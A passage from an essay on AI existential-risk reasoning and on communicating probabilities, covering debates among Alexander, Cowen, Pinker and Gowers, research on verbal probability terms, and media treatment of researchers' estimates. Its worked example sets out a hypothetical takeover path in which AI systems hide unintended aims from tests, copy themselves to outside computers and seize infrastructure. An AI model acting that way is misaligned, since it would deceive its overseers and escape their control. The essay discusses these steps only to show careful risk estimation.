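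The argument turned out to have a gap. The physicists had relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only exist on planets that have survived, so they would see the same thing even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a very low risk, which shows that an argument can have a serious flaw and a true conclusion.

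Physicists have been even more confident about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a dangerous black hole. Nobody can be that sure they have made no mistake. Ord and colleagues say the best remedy is to have several independent arguments, so that if one fails the others remain. They praise a safety study co-written by Mangano for taking this approach.

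Some critics worried that the formula would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

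### When not knowing becomes a reason to relax

A reader who distrusts every argument about AI still has to rely on a fallback estimate of the risk, and may assume without noticing that it is close to zero. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it.

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of treating uncertainty about AI as a reason to think it will be safe ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and nobody can foresee those of AI. He was distressed when people argued themselves into worrying about extinction, especially through nine-part arguments full of new concepts. He called extinction a distant possibility, like every other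 imagined future, and thought humanity should go ahead with AI.

Alexander considered three interpretations of Cowen's argument and rejected them all. One was that disasters on this scale are so rare that uncertain arguments can't outweigh the low base rate. Alexander objected that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would be reassured because alien starships have never killed anyone.

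Cowen might instead mean that there are a hundred possible futures, each with about a 1% chance. Alexander replied by listing things the aliens might want, such as studying humans, buying uranium or colonising Venus. Listing more harmless goals doesn't make the ship safer, because the goals needn't be equally likely.

The remaining interpretation was that an unproved danger counts as no danger. Alexander compared this to some doctors' early statements that there was no evidence the coronavirus could spread between people. The virus could spread that way, but nobody had yet done the studies.

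A better defense of Cowen than any of these is his argument that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they speculate. That is a reason to trust arguments built on such speculation less, and it fits the research on imagination and explanation. But it lowers only the trust figure in the formula. Cowen would also need to say what probability he falls back on, and why.

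Alexander's rule for complete ignorance is to give a statement a 50% chance of being true. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", where "bloxors" and "greeblic" are meaningless. The rule can't serve as a fallback for AI either, because the answer would again depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Ignorance isn't evidence of danger or of safety. Alexander didn't use the rule for AI. He gave extinction a 33% chance after thinking about the question at length, and said that anyone with a different estimate should make a specific case for it.

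### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In 2023 *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post on Cowen's blog, quoted a complaint from Pinker's dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania. Cowen called it harsh but close to his own view. Pinker thought that people worried about extinction started with a couple of assumptions and kept adding dubious ones until their conclusions were far removed from experience and plausibility. In his words, their reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". He also thought they ignored evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and the many practical problems that spoil real-world plans.

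Pinker is right that each new assumption is another chance to be wrong, and that a plan to take over the world would meet many obstacles. But growing ignorance is a reason to trust the argument less, which moves the reader towards the fallback view. To conclude that the danger is negligible, Pinker also needs positive reasons to think AI will be safe.

Pinker gave some of these reasons in autumn 2026, after Alexander challenged him to a public debate on 20 September, saying that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous for long enough. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that debates with an audience vote reward cheap shots and reduce a complex question to two sides. He apologises for any unintended offence and praises Alexander's integrity. He still considers most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the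 one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, but says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

In the letter's first argument, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

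Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. He said his case didn't require intelligence to be anything mysterious. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just below human level. He added that different mental abilities tend to correlate in people, in rats and across generations of AI models.

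Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he pointed out that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Models soon overcame such failures, and by the time of Alexander's letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

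This record is a strong reason to discount Pinker's judgment about what AI will be unable to do. It has limited relevance to the rest of the argument, because many skeptical forecasters also expect AI to surpass people and still think humanity will keep control. Progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 also doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. A system that reasons better than any human might still have to wait months for test results, which would slow any plan to overpower people and give them more time to notice it. Pinker would have to show that this delay is long enough to matter.

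Much of the exchange was about the speakers rather than AI, as Sperber and colleagues might have predicted. Alexander had accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally, and Pinker denied making personal attacks. Alexander wrote that he would like to read Pinker's words aloud on stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. In November, Pinker used "Really? *Really?*" as the heading above the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. He had expressed skepticism about such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and remained unpersuaded. He noted that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from one in five to one in three.

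### Timothy Gowers's change of mind

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, moved in the other direction that autumn. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI might kill everyone, but it was never published. Gowers suspects this was mainly because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and offered little beyond the objections that occur to everyone first. His main objection then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people.

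Gowers now thinks of such debates as having layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that come to mind immediately, the next holds the standard replies, and the third holds the answers to those replies. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument whose rebuttal they could find in seconds, and he came to see that he had been doing the same about AI. He asks people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons to recognise that replies exist and that they need to answer those replies, though he doesn't ask readers to agree that the risk is high.

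He also admits that he had avoided the subject because he worried that if he came to believe AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. He compares this to refusing, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. This kind of avoidance isn't a response to any weakness in the argument, and a skeptic can ask whether something similar explains their own reluctance.

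A colleague's decision prompted Gowers to look again at the risk from AI. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the paper that sorts AI disasters by who intended the killing, won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think about it. He later learned some disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident. At a conference dinner, another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected.

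Alexander's experience with Velikovsky is a warning about this method, because he also read one rebuttal after another and found each as convincing as the last. Gowers is better placed in some ways, since he has spent his career checking long arguments, but he says he is no expert on AI. His reading was also open to the selection effect that worried Sempere, because Tsimerman, Wang, Yudkowsky and Soares all take the danger seriously. A book by people who have spent decades on one side will usually have an answer to a newcomer's objections. Gowers did read some critical reviews of the book first, which lowered his expectations. He gives no probability of his own and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

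## How to state an uncertain scenario without overstating or understating it

Gowers could leave out a probability because he was explaining a change of mind. That is harder when describing a particular way AI could cause a catastrophe. Readers will infer a probability from the tone, the amount of detail and words such as "could" or "likely", and it may differ from the writer's own estimate.

A writer can inform readers without winning their agreement. She has informed them if they can say roughly how likely she thinks the event is, and why, even if their own estimates don't move towards hers. Someone who finishes her article thinking "she says 5%, but I'd still say 0.1%" has understood it and disagrees. Experiments on communicating uncertainty mostly measure what people think an author meant or how much they trust the source, so a format that does well in them may not change anyone's mind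 about AI.

### Words or numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told Kent that he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

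The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, tried to prevent confusion over probability terms by publishing a table of definitions. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and put numbers on the terms. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the table.

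Budescu (2016) describes a later study with samples from many countries. In every sample, people took the panel's statements to be much closer to 50% than the panel intended. If readers interpret statements about AI the same way, "very unlikely" will make a catastrophe sound more likely than the writer believes, and "very likely" will make it sound less likely. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalyzed the 2009 data and found that negative wording made the misreading worse. Estimates for "very unlikely" were closer to the middle of the scale, and more spread out, than those for "very likely".

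The error can be very large for small risks. On European medicine labels, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pools 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, a hundred times the top of the official range.

Putting the number next to the word helps. In Budescu's later study, people who saw phrases such as "very likely (greater than 90%)" in every sentence gave interpretations closer to the intended meanings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the verbal scale used by American intelligence agencies on 924 people. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, a second could click to open a table of ranges, a third could hold the mouse over a term to see its range, and a fourth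 got no numbers. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, 66% of interpretations matched the official meanings, compared with 32% without numbers.

Verma, Howgego and Padma report that Budescu wanted the IPCC to adopt the combined format because he feared that cautious readings would dilute its message, and that two Indian IPCC authors disagreed with the proposal. A co-author of the reanalysis recalls in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that the panel did amend its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 paper.

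A writer on AI can't simply borrow one of these scales, because most are too coarse at the low end. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers both Carlsmith's original 5% and the 0.1% that the median skeptic gave in the adversarial collaboration. Two people could agree on the phrase even if one's probability was fifty times the other's. The scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three, on which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO.

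Informal phrases are harder still to interpret. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, a "realistic possibility" is 40–50% and "unlikely" is 25–35%, so the phrase would contradict itself. Mowshowitz wasn't using that scale, but his readers have no other way to turn the phrase into a number.

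The wording of a probability can also affect what readers decide. In 1999 Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told people about a migraine patient who was considering a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended the treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean roughly the same probability. Among those told that the chance was 30–35%, a little over half recommended it. Two writers with the same credence in an AI takeover may therefore leave readers with opposite impressions if one says there is "some possibility" of a takeover and the other says it is "quite uncertain".

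### Saying how uncertain the estimate is

Many experts worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit doubt. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. People read about figures such as the number of unemployed. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range around it, and others read that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

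That is a good reason to prefer "5%, and probably between 2% and 10%" to "about 5%, though nobody can really know". But van der Bles and colleagues used facts about the present that official bodies measure. People may react differently to a range around a personal judgment about the end of humanity.

A writer who gives a range for a credence, such as 2% to 10%, also needs to explain what the range means, because readers can't tell from the numbers. She might mean that her estimate would probably stay in that range after another month of research, or that most forecasters she respects give figures in it. Readers still need her best estimate, because two people can give the same range and hold credences near opposite ends of it.

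### Are p(doom) figures worth giving?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can justify a probability with records of similar events, as insurers do for house fires; with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for orbits; or with their own past accuracy. AI extinction has no past cases and no established theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could measure forecasting skill on unique or very rare events.

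The arithmetic of scoring supports that last point. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If the right probability is p and a forecaster states q, the average penalty for the error is

(q − p)².

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 1% when the right answer is 0.1% adds about 0.00008 to their expected score. Saying 60% when the right answer is 50% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every small risk tenfold and still have an excellent record.

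Other critics think the figures mislead people. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. In her view, people who accept an expert's figure are trusting a reputation rather than a method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the word "expert" is similarly misleading, because when the head of alignment science at an AI company says 10%, most people assume that some field of study has produced the number. Gold accepts that credences are useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but wants AI companies' employees to warn the public without them.

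These are strong objections to treating p(doom) as a measurement, but they don't show that words would be better. "Serious risk" has no more data behind it than "10%", and Kent's colleagues showed how much disagreement such a phrase can hide. Harford describes the same weakness in economic forecasts. A pundit who says a country "may soon" face a currency crisis sounds authoritative, but no outcome could prove the pundit wrong. With numbers, people can at least see that they disagree, and by how much. A critic can also multiply the probabilities someone gives for each step and check the result against their total, which nobody can do with "fairly likely" and "quite possible".

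A reasonable compromise is to give the number and say plainly where it came from, such as "this is my judgment after reading the arguments, and no data or model produced it". That answers Gold's complaint about false authority, but the advice is untested, and readers may remember only the 10%.

Giving several probabilities can help if each is for a different question. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and has also called the existential risk "more than 50%". The second figure has no deadline, so the two might be consistent. Hinton might also have changed his mind, or allowed for the views of less worried colleagues in the lower figure. When the reason for the difference is unclear, a journalist can quote whichever number suits the story.

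Some of the most useful forecasts are conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the interviewer's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The forecast gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI development. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that prevents this should put the overall chance at 20%. Dropping either the condition or "powerful enough to" makes the forecast sound more pessimistic than it is, since a slowdown could happen and a system could have that power without ever using it.

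### Storylines and scenario planning

An accurate number can also leave out what matters. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios, in which planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have led them to expect laptops and games consoles.

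Some climate scientists have responded to a similar problem by choosing to describe events without giving their probability. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out this approach in 2018. They use "storyline" to mean a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how plausible future events might unfold. They ask what would drive the events, whether those drivers are plausible, and what would follow if they occurred.

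For example, climate models disagree about how much winter rainfall the Mediterranean region will lose. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd traced much of the disagreement to how strongly the air high above the tropics warms and how the winds around the Arctic change. They described four storylines, one for each combination of strong or weak change in these two factors. A water manager can then ask whether the reservoirs would cope in the driest storyline, a case that an average of all the models would hide.

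Shepherd and colleagues argue that people respond to risk more readily when they think about events than about probabilities, and that storylines let planners work backwards from a weak point, such as a dam. They also think storylines guard against false precision. These are arguments rather than experimental results.

Scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s, also presents several futures, usually without probabilities. It is used to test an organisation's plans, so its scenarios may differ in politics, prices and fashion as well as in physical causes. Climate storylines have a firmer basis because well-established physics limits what can follow from a given event. There is no comparable theory of how a very capable AI system would behave, so an AI "storyline" is more like one of Shell's scenarios than one of Shepherd's storylines.

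Leaving out the probability can also mislead readers, because the research on imagination suggests that a detailed story will raise many readers' estimates of its likelihood whether or not the author gives a number. A writer can reduce the problem by starting from an explicit "if" and stating the probability of that condition separately. A scenario that begins "If a company discovered that its best system was deceiving it and carried on, this is what could happen next" is a useful stress test, even for someone who thinks the company would almost certainly stop.

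A list of premises shows readers where the doubt lies and lets them substitute their own numbers, but it gives them little idea of what the events would be like. It also doesn't guarantee good arithmetic, since the obstetricians who considered the separate steps first still overestimated the overall chance. A story and a list work well together if the story illustrates one path and the list shows which events on that path the argument needs.

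### How readers took Evan Hubinger's 10%

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his reply, which Maxwell (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

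This forecast is clear in some ways, since it gives an outcome, a period and a number, and the outcome is more definite than in many such statements. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, whose title uses a phrase from the researcher Samuel Marks, Benthall (2026) objects to the phrase because it is hard to see what would count as similarly bad. But Hubinger gave no upper limit, so ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and he didn't say how he arrived at it.

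The figure changed as people repeated it. CBS News kept the "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell's headline has a flat 10%, and her opening sentence adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. That condition could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 40% chance that companies fail to develop proper safeguards, a 25% chance of extinction if they fail, and none if they succeed. The overall risk is then 10%. A reader who thought 10% was the risk *without* safeguards would multiply it by 40% and get an overall risk of 4%.

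Shendruk changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030". The confusion probably came from Coxon's phrase "end of the decade", which Hubinger had just endorsed. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, also attributes the 10% to Coxon and restates it as a newborn's chance of dying because of AI before middle school. The arithmetic is fair, because if everyone dies, the child does too, but the restatement is far more vivid than a percentage. Cantrill used it to show how extraordinary the claim was and to ask for equally extraordinary evidence, but a frightened parent might take it as a reason to believe the claim. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* jokingly compared the figure with the New York Jets' chance of reaching the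 playoffs.

Hinton told a BBC interviewer that the estimate was "not unreasonable", and she answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, uses this exchange to argue that the real problem is the framing. He thinks the industry has taught the public to treat its employees as authorities on the fate of humanity, and a better estimate would not correct that. Security experts interviewed by Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight because of incidents already on record, so they could support precautions without accepting Hubinger's figure.

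The post probably spread for reasons other than its wording. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) points out that researchers had issued such warnings for years to little effect. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and AI's recent successes in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen, and that fear is the simplest story to pass on.

### How readers took Buck Shlegeris's 20%

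Two months later the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to the AI Futures Project's November forecast with a much longer post. According to Wennerberg, he thought there was "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year AI misalignment would prevent "you" from living normally, because you might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons.

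This covers a much broader outcome than Hubinger's statement, though it looks more alarming because it gives twice the probability in a tenth of the time. The 20% could, for example, consist of a 2% chance that you are dead, a 1% chance that you are enslaved, and a 17% chance that a war or other disaster has disrupted your life. A reader who remembered only "a 20% chance of being dead or enslaved" would then overestimate that danger nearly sevenfold. Shlegeris didn't divide up the 20%, so readers can't tell how much of it is death.

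Wennerberg thought that Shlegeris had obscured the threat with dry qualifications, whereas Hubinger had announced possible extinction like "a fun little factoid". The *New York Times* reporter Joe Bernstein wondered how anyone could believe the apocalypse was near and respond with a long, carefully worded post. Wennerberg and Bernstein were both judging sincerity by tone, so the qualifications that make a careful writer's estimate more accurate may also make readers doubt that the writer means it.

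The qualifications soon disappeared. Wilkins (2026) put the most frightening words in the headline, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The article prints nearly the same sentence as part of a lecture by Christiano, without the examples of collateral damage. Wennerberg had quoted it five days earlier as Shlegeris's, so one of the two attributions is probably wrong.

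These readers all chose to write about the statements in public, so they are a poor guide to what most people thought. Their mistakes still suggest putting the outcome, date, condition and number into one short sentence that someone can copy whole. Nobody has tested whether this would stop journalists from changing those details.

### Rewriting an invented claim

Suppose a columnist writes, "Once AI does its own research, we could easily lose control of it for good." Readers can't tell whether "could easily" means 5% or 60%, or when this might happen.

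The columnist begins with the outcome and date. Mowshowitz lists several events that people confuse when they discuss AI timelines, including the loss of any real ability to change course, a visible takeover and the death of every human. The columnist means a takeover, which she defines as AI systems controlling, against their developers' wishes, most of the world's electricity, chip factories and weapons for at least a year by the end of 2040. She drops "for good" because nobody could check it by then. Forecasting tournaments need definitions like this to score answers, but nobody has tested how they affect readers of a newspaper column.

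Next she asks, for each event in her scenario, whether the takeover could happen without it. In her draft, a system copies itself to computers outside the company. That would help the system, but it might not be necessary if people were already handing it control, so she marks the step as optional.

| Step | Role | Best estimate, assuming the required steps above it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, too fast for people to check | Required | 75% | 60–90% |
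| 2. The systems doing it have aims nobody intended and hide them from tests | Required | 25% | 10–40% |
| 3. Nobody finds and corrects this before the systems are in wide use | Required | 40% | 25–60% |
| A system copies itself to outside computers | Optional | 30% | 15–50% |
| 4. The systems take control and keep it for a year | Required | 30% | 10–50% |

She thinks step 4 has a 44% chance if a system has copied itself and a 24% chance if it hasn't. She puts the chance of copying at 30%, so the overall chance of step 4 is 30% × 44% + 70% × 24%, or 30%. She multiplies the chances of the four required steps, leaving out the optional one, and gets about 2.3%. She then adds one percentage point for takeovers that skip a step, which makes about 3%.

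Before doing any of this, she had written down a direct estimate of 8%. The gap could mean that she had committed the multiple-stage fallacy or that her direct estimate was too high, so she checks both estimates. She had estimated step 3 while picturing an ordinary flawed system. Under step 2, the system hides its aims from tests, which would make it much harder to catch, so she raises step 3 to 55%, with a range of 35–70%. Her direct estimate had included people using obedient AI to seize power, which her definition excludes. Removing that lowers it to 6%. The probabilities of the required steps now multiply to about 3%, and the extra percentage point for other routes brings the total to about 4%. She can't find a reason to prefer 4% or 6%, so she settles on 5% and tells readers about both figures.

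Multiplying the low ends of all four ranges gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 13%. Either extreme would be right only if she had erred in the same direction at every step, so she expects her estimate to stay within 2–10% after further study.

It is reasonable to check the product of the steps' probabilities against a direct estimate, because the comparison can expose a mistake. But a writer could also adjust the steps until they produce the answer she wanted. The columnist guards against this by recording her direct estimate first and changing a step only for a reason she can state.

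She then explains why the takeover probably won't happen, in as much detail as she gave the danger. On her revised numbers, AI research still depends on people in 25 of every 100 futures, perhaps because experiments are slow or governments restrict automation. In another 56, training produces the aims developers wanted, or the systems fail to hide their flaws. In 8 more, people catch the hidden aims in time. In 7, the systems try to take control and fail, perhaps because people still run the power stations. The experiments on unpacking and on explaining rival outcomes indirectly support giving both outcomes equal detail.

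Finally, she names observations that would change her estimate, which is now 5%. She sees a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, investigators will discover that a widely used model passed its safety tests and then worked against its developers for months. That would raise her estimate to 12%. Otherwise she will lower it to a little over 3%, so that the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 5%. She also sees a 30% chance that, two years running, outside auditors will find every hidden aim that researchers plant in leading models as a test. That would lower her estimate to 3%. Otherwise she will raise it to about 6%. The adversarial collaboration used similar questions to locate disagreements, but its participants still disagreed at the end.

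Her rewritten claim reads:

> There is about a 5% chance that, by the end of 2040, AI systems will have controlled most of the world's electricity, chip factories and weapons for at least a year, against the wishes of the people who built them. This figure is a personal judgment, and more research would probably leave it between 2% and 10%. Multiplying the probabilities of the required steps and adding one percentage point for other routes gave 4%, and a direct estimate gave 6%. For this to happen, AI would probably have to take over most research at a leading company, acquire aims that nobody intended, escape detection and then defeat every attempt to regain control. This most likely won't happen, because training may well produce the intended aims, and people would have several chances to notice and stop a system that went wrong. The estimate would rise to 12% if a widely used model turned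 out to have deceived its developers for months, and fall to 3% if auditors could reliably find hidden aims.

The experiments on verbal probabilities give good reason to expect that readers of this version would understand more accurately what the columnist believes. They don't show that more readers would agree with her, and agreement may even fall, because someone who puts the probability at 0.5% can accept "could easily lose control" but has to disagree with 5%.
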